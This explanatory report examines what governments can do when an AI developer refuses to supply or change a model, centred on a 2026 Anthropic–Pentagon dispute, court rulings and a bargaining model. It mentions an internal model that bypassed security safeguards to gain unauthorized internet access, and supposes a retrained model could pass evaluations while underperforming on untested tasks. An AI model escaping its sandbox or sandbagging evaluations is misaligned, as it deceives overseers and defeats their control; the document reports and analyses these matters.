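# What governments can do when an AI developer refuses to supply or change a system

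## What governments ask of AI developers and how a developer can refuse

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few private companies, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the lead, build these models and sell access to them. Their customers include government agencies, which use the models to write software, analyze intelligence and look for weaknesses in computer networks.

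An AI developer may refuse to sell to the military, sell only if the buyer agrees to avoid certain uses, or withhold a new model because it considers general release too dangerous. A legislature or executive that still wants the system has options ranging from buying elsewhere to taking over the company, and these rest on different legal powers. How well each option works depends on what the government is asking for and which part of the product the developer controls.

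### How a model reaches its users

An AI model is a neural network, a program whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the network and gradually corrects those numbers until it predicts the data well. This can take months on thousands of specialized chips. Further training then shapes how the model behaves with users. The final numbers are called weights, and anyone who has them and enough computing hardware can run the model. Developers own some of that hardware and rent much of the rest from cloud companies. Customers normally send requests over a network and receive answers without having the weights themselves.

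Developers tend to release a model in stages. Their own employees use it first, selected partners may then get it on special terms, and the public gets it last, if at all. A withheld model is one that its developer has built but not offered to the public, though chosen users may have access. Developers were withholding models before the current disputes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that the company delayed the first version of Claude, its main model family, by roughly six months just before ChatGPT appeared. He said the company was unsure the model was safe and did not want to start a race.

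### Three layers of restriction

Even a model on general sale comes with limits. The most detailed public account of them is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. It describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. The deepest is trained refusal, a learned tendency to decline certain requests, which is in the model's weights regardless of what any contract says. The second is monitoring software that detects harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervenes. The third is the usage policy, a set of contract terms that restrict what the customer may do but don't change the model.

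A developer can drop a usage policy by signing a document. Removing monitoring requires changing the software around the model, and removing a trained refusal requires more training, the results of which are uncertain.

A usage policy can also prohibit something that no technical safeguard prevents. Claude Gov, Anthropic's line of models for national security customers, has a monitor that records risk scores but cannot interfere with the model, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the commercial one and permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Those two prohibitions were the most disputed in the industry, yet Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and no direct view of what the Pentagon did with the model,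 so it relied on the Pentagon's written promise.

Agencies sometimes run into restrictions that weren't meant for them. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The court found no sign that the agency suspected malice or negligence, or was unhappy with the outcome.

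### Five demands

A government's mildest demand is for faster access to a product already on sale. Customers compete for access to AI models because every answer uses chip time, which is limited. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, describes a demand under which the government would get the same service through Anthropic's programming interface as other customers, but ahead of them. The government would issue a priority order, which a company must fill before its other orders, under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute for directing private industry in the name of national defense. Agencies have regularly used such orders in defense procurement, including for software and IT services.

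A government may instead want the same product without its usage policy. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic that it would have to accept "all lawful uses" before Claude could go on GenAI.mil, a new military platform. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The dispute led to the company's exclusion from federal business and to the lawsuit. It is debatable whether the Pentagon was asking for an existing product. Rozenshtein writes that the government can argue that the weights are identical and only the terms of sale change, while Anthropic can answer that it doesn't sell Claude without restrictions to anyone.

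Access to a withheld model is a larger request, because the developer usually has a reason other than price for withholding it. An official who asks for such a model is asking the company to set aside its own judgment about danger, or to make an exception to it. In August 2026, a top official at the National Security Agency said the agency wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The agency has a key role in a government program for testing models, but the program is voluntary for developers.

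A demand for a modified or retrained model requires the developer to do new work, not just hand over an existing system. An order to remove Claude's trained refusals on weapons and surveillance would be one example. The closest precedent Rozenshtein finds is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software for unlocking iPhones, which one magistrate judge refused to order. Developers do tailor models for governments voluntarily, as with Claude Gov, but that is not a precedent for forcing unwilling engineers to do so.

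The most intrusive demand is for the model's weights. A government with the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model without the developer's consent, and the developer loses control of its most valuable property. The United States has only a weak precedent for this. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, required AI companies to report to the government about their weights, but not to hand them over.

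### Who refuses, and in what way

The company's management is the most obvious party to refuse, and its simplest option is to decline the contract. Amodei did so on February 26, 2026, when he wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He had also repeatedly offered to help move Claude off the Pentagon's systems if the department preferred another vendor, which would have been a cooperative withdrawal of the product. An abrupt withdrawal would hurt a customer far more if the model runs on the developer's servers than if a copy already runs on government systems.

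Employees have some power of their own, since retraining a model takes people who know how. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names OpenAI researchers among the signers of a petition called "Pacing the Frontier"; one of them, Leo Gao, compared the coming growth in AI capability to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. The petition was about the speed of development, not government orders, but people who sign such a petition publicly might well refuse a task they object to, or leave. Amodei has said that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for, which suggests that a company that gave in to a government could lose some of the staff needed to carry out the order.

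A cloud host could also hold up delivery by declining to run a model, even if the developer were willing to supply it. Claude Gov reached its users through partner platforms, and both cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before it goes into operational use.

Slow or poor work is the form of refusal that a government would find hardest to prove. In a March 2026 memorandum, Pentagon officials warned that Anthropic might go further and disable Claude or alter its behavior in the middle of military operations. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found unrebutted evidence that the company could do neither, because a deployed model is static, Anthropic cannot access it, and the only way to update it is to train a replacement. A reluctant developer could train that replacement slowly or badly. Evaluators test a new model with prompts that imitate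 real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people. A model retrained with little effort might pass these tests but perform poorly on tasks that nobody tested, and an official would struggle to tell reluctance from ordinary technical difficulty.

A developer can also challenge a demand openly in court, sometimes while complying with it. Defying a formal order under the Defense Production Act risks criminal penalties, so Rozenshtein expects a developer to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days.

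### Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a program called Project Glasswing and a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it would not release to the public. Anthropic attributed the decision to a "large increase in capabilities" in the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release. The most important capability was hacking. Anthropic said on its project page that the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in critical infrastructure. Selected partners could use the model for defensive work, at $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens.

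The US government first reacted by seeking access to Mythos, although it had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products less than six weeks earlier. Agencies were soon asking the Office of Management and Budget whether they could use the model, and the White House was discussing terms with the company, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Amodei went to the White House on April 17 for a meeting that both sides described warmly, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that the administration was seeking wider access to the model. The NSA and NASA began deploying it around the same time, according to news reports that the court later cited.

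By the end of the month the White House was also trying to limit who else could use Mythos. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that Anthropic planned to add roughly 70 companies, for a total of about 120 organizations, and that an anonymous administration official said the White House had told the company it was opposed. The White House objected partly on security grounds. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, and other officials also believed that Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors and worried about how much would be left for the government. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), a company spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that talks about additional partners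 were continuing.

In the same weeks, the government asked for access to a withheld model and for something close to priority on it, without formally ordering either. Persuasion got it much of what it wanted, but not a lasting veto. Anthropic widened the partner program, adding many organizations that maintain widely used software, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing*. On June 9, after about nine weeks of withholding, it released a model of the same class, Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards against use for hacking and sensitive biology. A sister version with some safeguards lifted, Mythos 5, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers in collaboration with the US government, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

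### The pause of November 2026

Anthropic again held back frontier models in the fall. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and described voluntary steps that the company had already taken towards them, which some press reports conflated. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which are part of the monitoring layer. Anthropic had also restricted its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its controls.

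The six-week delay in the headlines was a separate step, in which Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists the main purposes as securing the model's weights and improving its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. Amodei said no security incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's delay in September had a more urgent cause, an internal model that had bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access.

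A government that wanted these systems would face a different problem with each step. The paused models already exist, so an agency could ask for access to them. It could even argue that the reason for the pause does not apply to it, since Claude Gov already runs without a monitor that can intervene. Anthropic has put off pretraining the other model, so a government could get it only by ordering the company to train it. That would mean directing months of skilled work by a company that thinks the work is premature.

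Neither Lotz's coverage of the announcement nor the Associated Press story that ABC News ran as *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) mentions an official demand of either kind. Instead, Amodei called for government to make testing mandatory and to have the power to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching progress on safety.

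### Where the power to give an order comes from

An American president can order a company to comply after it refuses only if a statute or the Constitution authorizes the order. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 1952 when it struck down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. The powers that statutes grant are also limited. The statute that the Pentagon cited against Anthropic lets the secretary exclude a risky supplier from certain sensitive national security systems. The US District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that it does not authorize the secretary to keep the company out of other agencies or to make every defense contractor stop working with it. Judges have also grown wary of officials who claim vast powers from ambiguous text, an approach known as the major questions doctrine. The Supreme Court recently used it against the core of the Trump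 administration's emergency tariffs.

Congress is in a stronger position because it can pass a law granting the missing power. It could set rules for military use of AI, which Rozenshtein thinks it should have done before the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, or it could require developers to supply models on stated terms. The Constitution would still limit such a law. The court held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech and the Fifth Amendment by denying it due process, and Congress cannot authorize either violation by statute. A law that compelled retraining would also raise the question, which no court has settled, of whether a developer's choices about what its model will and will not do are protected expression.

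## Estimating how much pressure a government can apply

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets a US agency exclude a supplier's products from its systems and those of its contractors, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without its restrictions. Anthropic refused. Whether such threats work depends on the government's leverage, meaning its ability to make refusing worse for the developer than complying, given what the government can obtain elsewhere. A simple bargaining model splits leverage into quantities that officials and companies can roughly estimate.

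### The two sides' calculations

The developer complies when

p × F + B > C

Here F is the size of the penalty that the government threatens, p is the probability that the penalty survives in court, B is the business that the developer loses whatever the courts decide, and C is the cost it attaches to complying. The government gains by insisting only when

V − D > S

where V is the value of the product on the terms the government wants, D is the cost of delay and conflict, and S is the value of the best substitute.

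Lawyers can estimate p only roughly. It rises when a statute clearly authorizes the penalty and officials follow the required procedure, and it falls when they go beyond the text or seem to be punishing criticism. Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws over the same dispute. A San Francisco judge struck down one designation in August, and a Washington appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The surviving penalty, exclusion from military contracts, was much smaller than the blocked one, which barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. A government that increases the penalty, F, may therefore lower p.

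B includes the government's own contract, since an agency can usually switch suppliers without punishing anyone. It also includes customers who leave before a court rules. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* summarizes the company's court filings from March. According to the filings, one partner had switched to a rival model for a Food and Drug Administration project, costing Anthropic an expected $100 million or more in future revenue. A financial technology customer had halved a $10 million contract, and the dispute had disrupted talks worth about $180 million with financial institutions.

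Slow courts increase these losses, even for a developer that is certain to win eventually. In April the Washington appeals court declined to suspend the designation while it heard the case. It described the harm to Anthropic as "relatively contained" and gave more weight to the military's need for AI during a conflict, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

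C depends on the demand. Dropping a usage policy takes far less labor than retraining a model, but the developer also has to consider what the customer might do with the system and who would get the blame if it failed.

Suppose unrestricted Claude is worth 100 units to the Pentagon, or 85 after subtracting the losses from a fight to get it. The Pentagon should then buy the best rival if that rival is worth 90, but fight if it is worth only 60. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had "many other vendors" to choose from, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon contract within hours of the designation (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*). If those vendors were as good as Hegseth implied, the product alone did not justify the conflict.

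Delay is harmful in this industry because models become outdated quickly. By the time the appeals court ruled, seven months after the ultimatum, Mythos Preview and Fable 5 had overtaken the Claude models at issue in February.

### Half of one percent

Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $25 million a quarter. The company's securities filing of November 2026 shows that this was a small fraction of its revenue. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, after growth of about 47 percent in that quarter and 144 percent in the one before. Working back from those growth rates gives revenue of about $11.6 billion for the second quarter and $4.74 billion for the first, when the dispute broke out. Investor documents described by Fortune (2026) in August give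 a first-quarter figure of $4.73 billion.

The Pentagon agreement was about 0.5 percent of Anthropic's revenue at the time of the ultimatum. By the third quarter, $25 million was about 0.15 percent of revenue. When a company grows this fast, a contract of fixed size quickly gives the government less leverage over it.

Even the 0.5 percent overstates the loss, because it measures sales rather than profit. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 19 percent in the second quarter, and at that rate $25 million in sales produces less than $5 million in adjusted operating profit. A company short of chips could also sell the freed computing time to other customers.

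### Adding the contractors

Hegseth's order of February 27 covered much more than the contract. It said no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had counted eight of the ten largest US companies as customers, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026), and many large companies sell something to the military.

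The table converts the executives' estimates to quarterly amounts and compares them with first-quarter revenue.

| What Anthropic would lose | Amount per quarter | Share of first-quarter revenue |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon agreement, at its maximum value | $25 million | 0.5% |
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts (over $150 million a year) | $38 million | 0.8% |
| All expected public-sector revenue (over $500 million a year) | $125 million | 2.6% |
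| Business lost to the full contractor ban, assuming $3 billion a year | $750 million | 16% |

The $3 billion figure is an assumption, because Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, wrote only that the government's actions could cost "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026, after adjusting for how broadly each customer was likely to read the order. Rao was also writing on behalf of Anthropic, which was suing and needed to show serious harm. The growth in Anthropic's revenue, which more than tripled between the first and third quarters, doesn't refute the estimate, because a judge suspended the contractor ban on March 26, less than a month after it began.

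Suppose that Anthropic would give up as much as $300 million a quarter to keep its two restrictions, a value of C invented for illustration. If refusing costs it only the Pentagon agreement, Anthropic loses $25 million and refuses. A contractor ban with a 20 percent chance of surviving in court adds an expected loss of 0.2 × $750 million, or $150 million. The total is then $175 million, and Anthropic still refuses. If the chance is 50 percent, the total is $400 million and Anthropic complies. Anthropic switches from refusing to complying when the chance passes about 37 percent, because the total then exceeds $300 million.

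The real Anthropic refused after Hegseth threatened to cut it off from the Pentagon's partners as well as the Pentagon. Either it thought a ban that broad was unlikely to last or it valued the restrictions very highly, and the refusal alone isn't enough to tell which.

Lost sales may also understate the pressure. A March commentary in Fortune (2026) warned that Anthropic might not remain viable in the United States if every federal contractor had to avoid it, and noted that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the government. Cloud companies that chose their military contracts over Anthropic would take away hardware it needs to run and train its models. Investors had valued the company at $380 billion in February, so even a 1 percent chance of destroying it would be an expected loss of $3.8 billion, 19 times the maximum value of the Pentagon agreement.

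A developer's finances affect how long it can hold out. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, but it had committed to about $895 billion in spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Rao warned in March that the government's actions would make it more expensive to raise money. If a company depends on investors to fund commitments this large, a threat can hurt it long before many customers leave.

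### The criminal penalty

The Defense Production Act looks weak by comparison. Under the U.S. Code, a person who willfully disobeys an order under the relevant part of the act can be fined up to $10,000, an amount Anthropic took in about every 16 seconds at its early-2026 rate. The person can also be imprisoned for up to a year, with or without the fine.

The fine matters much less than the possibility of prison, which a company can't take on for an executive. The government may also ask a court for an injunction, as the Code of Federal Regulations' *Violations, penalties, and remedies* (2020) notes. If a company ignored the injunction, the judge could punish it for contempt. So the act's force comes mostly from the courts' willingness to enforce an order, and the calculation again depends on p.

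### Threats that the government doesn't carry out

A government can benefit from a power without using it. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who wrote that the mere availability of an authority is sometimes "sufficient leverage to achieve a result through consultation." The developer has to decide before any court does, so it acts on its own estimate of p. If the developer gives in, nobody tests the government's legal position, and the government avoids most of the harm a conflict would do to it. If the government issues the order and loses, other developers learn that they can refuse too.

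The Defense Production Act is useful for pressuring a company because its limits are so unclear. In *A DPA for the 21st Century*, Baker (2021) found surprisingly little litigation over the act outside reviews of foreign investment, and most of the leading cases date from the 1950s. Baker also writes that talk of using the act during the coronavirus pandemic reinforced some people's belief that it lets the government take over industries, although many of its powers are narrow. A company that believes this will overestimate the consequences of refusing.

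The record on AI is mixed. Anthropic kept its two restrictions after Hegseth threatened to use the act. Other leading developers reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, but they did so before the February 24 meeting, so that threat cannot explain their decision. Agencies later obtained Mythos without a formal order, but Anthropic had its own reasons to give the people who defend government networks a model that finds security flaws.

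Hegseth also weakened his position by making two threats that depended on opposite assumptions. Excluding Anthropic is a credible threat if the Pentagon can manage without Claude (S is high), while compelling Anthropic to supply Claude is credible if it can't (S is low). A developer that hears both threats has reason to suspect that at least one is a bluff.

The contradiction also hurt the government in court. The US District Court for the Northern District of California treated the proposal to use the Defense Production Act as evidence that officials did not see Anthropic as a saboteur. It drew the same conclusion from a March 4 email, sent the day after the formal designation, in which a Pentagon official told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

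The government can answer that Claude could be valuable without restrictions but dangerous with them, which would make the two threats compatible. The Washington appeals court accepted something like the claim about danger when it cited the risk that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. Hegseth would still have had to persuade Anthropic that he was prepared to carry out either threat.

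### Models on sale and models withheld from everyone

If a model is on general sale, a government can put pressure on the developer by threatening to restrict its sale, because the developer earns money from it and other customers depend on it. Officials can also compare the model with rival products before deciding how much pressure to apply.

If the developer withholds a model from everyone, it loses no existing sales by refusing to sell it to the government, so the government has to threaten the company's other products. The developer has also shown that it will forgo revenue to withhold the model, which suggests a high C. The government's legal position is weaker too, because the regulations on priority orders let a company reject an order for "an item not supplied" unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. This lowers p, which reduces the value of the threat.

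The government may still want a withheld model more. If the model is well ahead of anything on sale, it has no close substitute and S is low. But officials who have never tested the model must rely on the developer's description, so they may not know whether V is large enough to justify a dispute.

Mythos Preview was an intermediate case. Selected partners could already buy it, so Anthropic would have found it harder to argue that it did not supply the item at all. Giving a government agency access also did not conflict with the company's reason for withholding the model from the public, so C was probably much lower than for a demand to release it to everyone.

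### Costs outside the model

The model assumes a developer can put a price on everything, including its reputation, but Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, called the designation's effect on sales to private customers "real but incalculable." Sales could also rise, since some customers may trust a company more after it refuses to permit surveillance.

Because AI has few experts, losing employees who object to a concession could hurt a developer more than losing a contract. Pentagon officials believed that Amodei's public refusal was partly a signal to Anthropic's staff and to engineers at rival companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). In court, 38 employees of major AI companies supported Anthropic, arguing that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers.

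Founders' convictions can make C so large that no realistic penalty exceeds it. Anthropic said that giving up its essential restrictions would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded." But those restrictions covered only two uses, which left room to bargain over the rest.

The model also covers only a single dispute, while governments and developers expect to deal with each other again. A developer may refuse a demand that would be easy to meet because it expects a harder one to follow. A government may punish a company whose product it could easily replace because it wants to influence other companies. Officials worried that Amodei's statement would "poison the well" with other AI companies, which may help explain why they didn't just buy from a competitor. Trade associations for government contractors told the court that their members feared similar treatment. A company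 with that fear might give in sooner next time, but it might also decide not to sell to the government at all.

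## Excluding a developer from government business

When a developer refuses a government's terms, the government can stop buying from it. American agencies need no special power to do this. Even the judge who ruled against the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic said the Pentagon was free to choose another AI vendor. Exclusion goes further. The government also refuses to consider the company for future contracts and may forbid other suppliers to use the company's products in government work. An agency needs a statute to do this, and the Pentagon used two against Anthropic in March 2026. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, called one of the resulting designations unprecedented.

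### How the talks broke down

Anthropic's relationship with the government went well for most of two years. Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon's security agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in June 2025 Claude received the highest level of cloud security certification for unclassified government work. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of other agencies, agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. Anthropic restricted the use of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous warfare throughout this period. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had not identified any supply chain risk from the company before March 2, 2026.

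Friction between Anthropic and the Pentagon began during talks over GenAI.mil in the fall of 2025. From December 4 until March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Michael says that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the restrictions. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but Michael later described the offer as a claim to "an approval role in the operational decision chain."

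The capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, by US forces on January 3, 2026, added to the mistrust. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites news reports in the court record that Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir, a defense contractor, about Claude's role in the operation. Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working." Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. The record in California does not show whether the executive who asked about the operation was worried about Claude's reliability, the law or something else. Nobody at Anthropic tried to stop Claude's use in the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the exclusion that the company had no objection to it.

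On January 9, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. His memorandum set out the policy under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism." After that, any exception for Anthropic would have departed from a department-wide rule, although Michael continued to negotiate.

Both sides also argued in public. Amodei called for "bright red lines" against AI abuses by democracies in a long essay in January, and discussed the subject with the New York Times on February 12. News stories quoted Hegseth saying the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." The private emails stayed polite, though both men complained in them about the press coverage.

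### The two disputed uses

Anthropic objected to autonomous warfare because it thought Claude could not yet do the job reliably. The model would classify an object as a military target, decide that the conditions for attacking it were met and launch the weapon, all without human involvement, so a mistake could kill people. Better models could in principle remove this objection.

The objection to mass surveillance was partly about the law. Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing statutes "[were] not written to address." If he is right, a promise to stay within the law would offer Americans little protection. He also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

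The Pentagon said it had no intention of using Claude for either use, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It objected to a supplier having a say over lawful military operations, which Hegseth called "veto power." Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology." A commander who plans to use Claude in an operation wants to know beforehand that nobody will dispute the contract while it is under way.

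If the Pentagon had no plans for either use, the restrictions would rarely have affected its work. But even if the two sides agreed about extreme cases, they disagreed about who should judge borderline ones, such as a large intelligence search that happens to include Americans. Under Anthropic's terms the company could object to such a search, while under the Pentagon's terms only the law would limit it.

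### From the ultimatum to the formal designations

At the meeting on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable." He did not suggest that the model was insecure. He then set the deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27, and Amodei publicly refused on the 26th.

In a social media post at 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted his order for the designation and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. He added that the company would continue to serve the department for up to six months.

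Michael wrote a four-page supporting risk memorandum on Monday, March 2, one business day after the posts, and Hegseth made the formal determinations on March 3. Anthropic received notice on March 4. The next day, the Pentagon's chief information officer told officials to remove the company's products from all systems within 180 days and to add the prohibition to contractors' agreements.

Other agencies had acted without waiting for a formal finding. A State Department message told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP and strip them out as a sub," meaning a subcontractor. The Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks, the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders, and the Treasury had removed the models by the end of the week. On March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes and Congress had assigned challenges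 under each to a different court.

### Two laws on supply chain risk

The older law is Section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. Congress enacted it in 2010 because it feared that the global trade in information technology left military networks open to attack. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, which include those used for intelligence, for commanding forces or as part of a weapon. The secretary must take these steps:

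1. Consult procurement officials. Pentagon regulations add that these officials must make a joint recommendation based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.
2. Determine in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.
3. Notify committees of Congress, and explain which less intrusive measures the department considered and why they would not work.

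The newer law is Section 4713 of Title 41, enacted in the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The head of an agency must similarly determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The agency can then refuse to contract with the supplier and bar its contractors from using the supplier as a subcontractor on the agency's work. The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond before the determination. If the agency head finds an urgent national security need, the agency can delay notice until "as soon as practicable" after addressing that need.

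The definitions of "supply chain risk" look alike, but small differences in wording decided the two cases.

| | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" | sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" |
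| What it might do this to | national security systems | covered information technology products |
| Notice before exclusion | not required by the statute | required unless the need is urgent |
| Court that hears a challenge | federal district court | D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days of notice |
| Outcome for Anthropic | won on August 27, 2026 | lost on September 25, 2026 |

### Judge Lin's ruling in California

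Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed Trump's directive, Hegseth's order and the designation under Section 3252. She suspended all three on March 26 and issued a final ruling on them on August 27.

The government conceded that no statute supported the contractor ban and asked Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote. She refused because the order took effect immediately, nobody had withdrawn it, and the Pentagon could enforce it by quietly declining to hire companies that disobeyed.

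Lin then held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in Section 3252. She read the law as targeting covert acts and hacks, while Anthropic had stated its position openly, and she called the government's reading "breathtakingly broad." The government's lawyers had argued that a company so hostile might turn to sabotage. But they had also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so their case depended on distrust of this one supplier. Lin found nothing linking a stubborn negotiating position to a plan to sabotage a model.

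The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but there was no discussion of such measures in the record or in his six identical letters to congressional committees. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, instead of the under secretary for intelligence.

For its First Amendment claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech. Lin found direct evidence of motive. Hegseth had accused the company in his post of "a master class in arrogance," and Michael had listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his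 memorandum as one of the reasons the company's risk level had risen.

The government answered that Anthropic's refusal to sign was enough to explain its actions. Lin doubted this for two main reasons. The restrictions had been in place for two years without causing alarm, and the Pentagon said in a court filing that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of contractual rights. If that was the true concern, signing on February 27 would not have removed it.

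The due process ruling also depended on Michael's misunderstanding. By labeling Anthropic an adversary and making it ineligible for government work, officials had taken away something the Fifth Amendment protects, so they owed the company notice and a chance to respond first. Lin thought a hearing would have made a difference, because Michael believed Anthropic could disable a model during an operation and the company could easily have corrected him. Michael repeated the claim in a declaration on March 17, but in his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risks of future updates.

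Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction and to have the designation set aside, but she left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with the company by lawful means. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers, and she ruled for some agencies that had taken only interim steps.

### The appeals court's ruling in Washington

Less than a month later, the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under Section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees. They had signaled their view at oral argument in May, when Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

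In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas began with facts that Anthropic did not dispute. The company trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks that government users requested. The statute covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Katsas read those words to include a developer that shapes its own model, even for good reasons. Bot Mutiny quotes his statement that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

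The majority also used that reading to answer Anthropic's best technical argument, that it has no way to reach a deployed model. It wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." The department will need new versions, and Anthropic decides how to train them.

The reasoning applies better to refusals trained into a model than to the contract terms in dispute. The D.C. Circuit linked the two by citing the disagreement over the overseas operation, which it said had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. A company that objects to a use on principle might train its next model to refuse it. Katsas thought the Pentagon could act on that possibility, while Lin had wanted evidence that Anthropic was likely to train a model that way.

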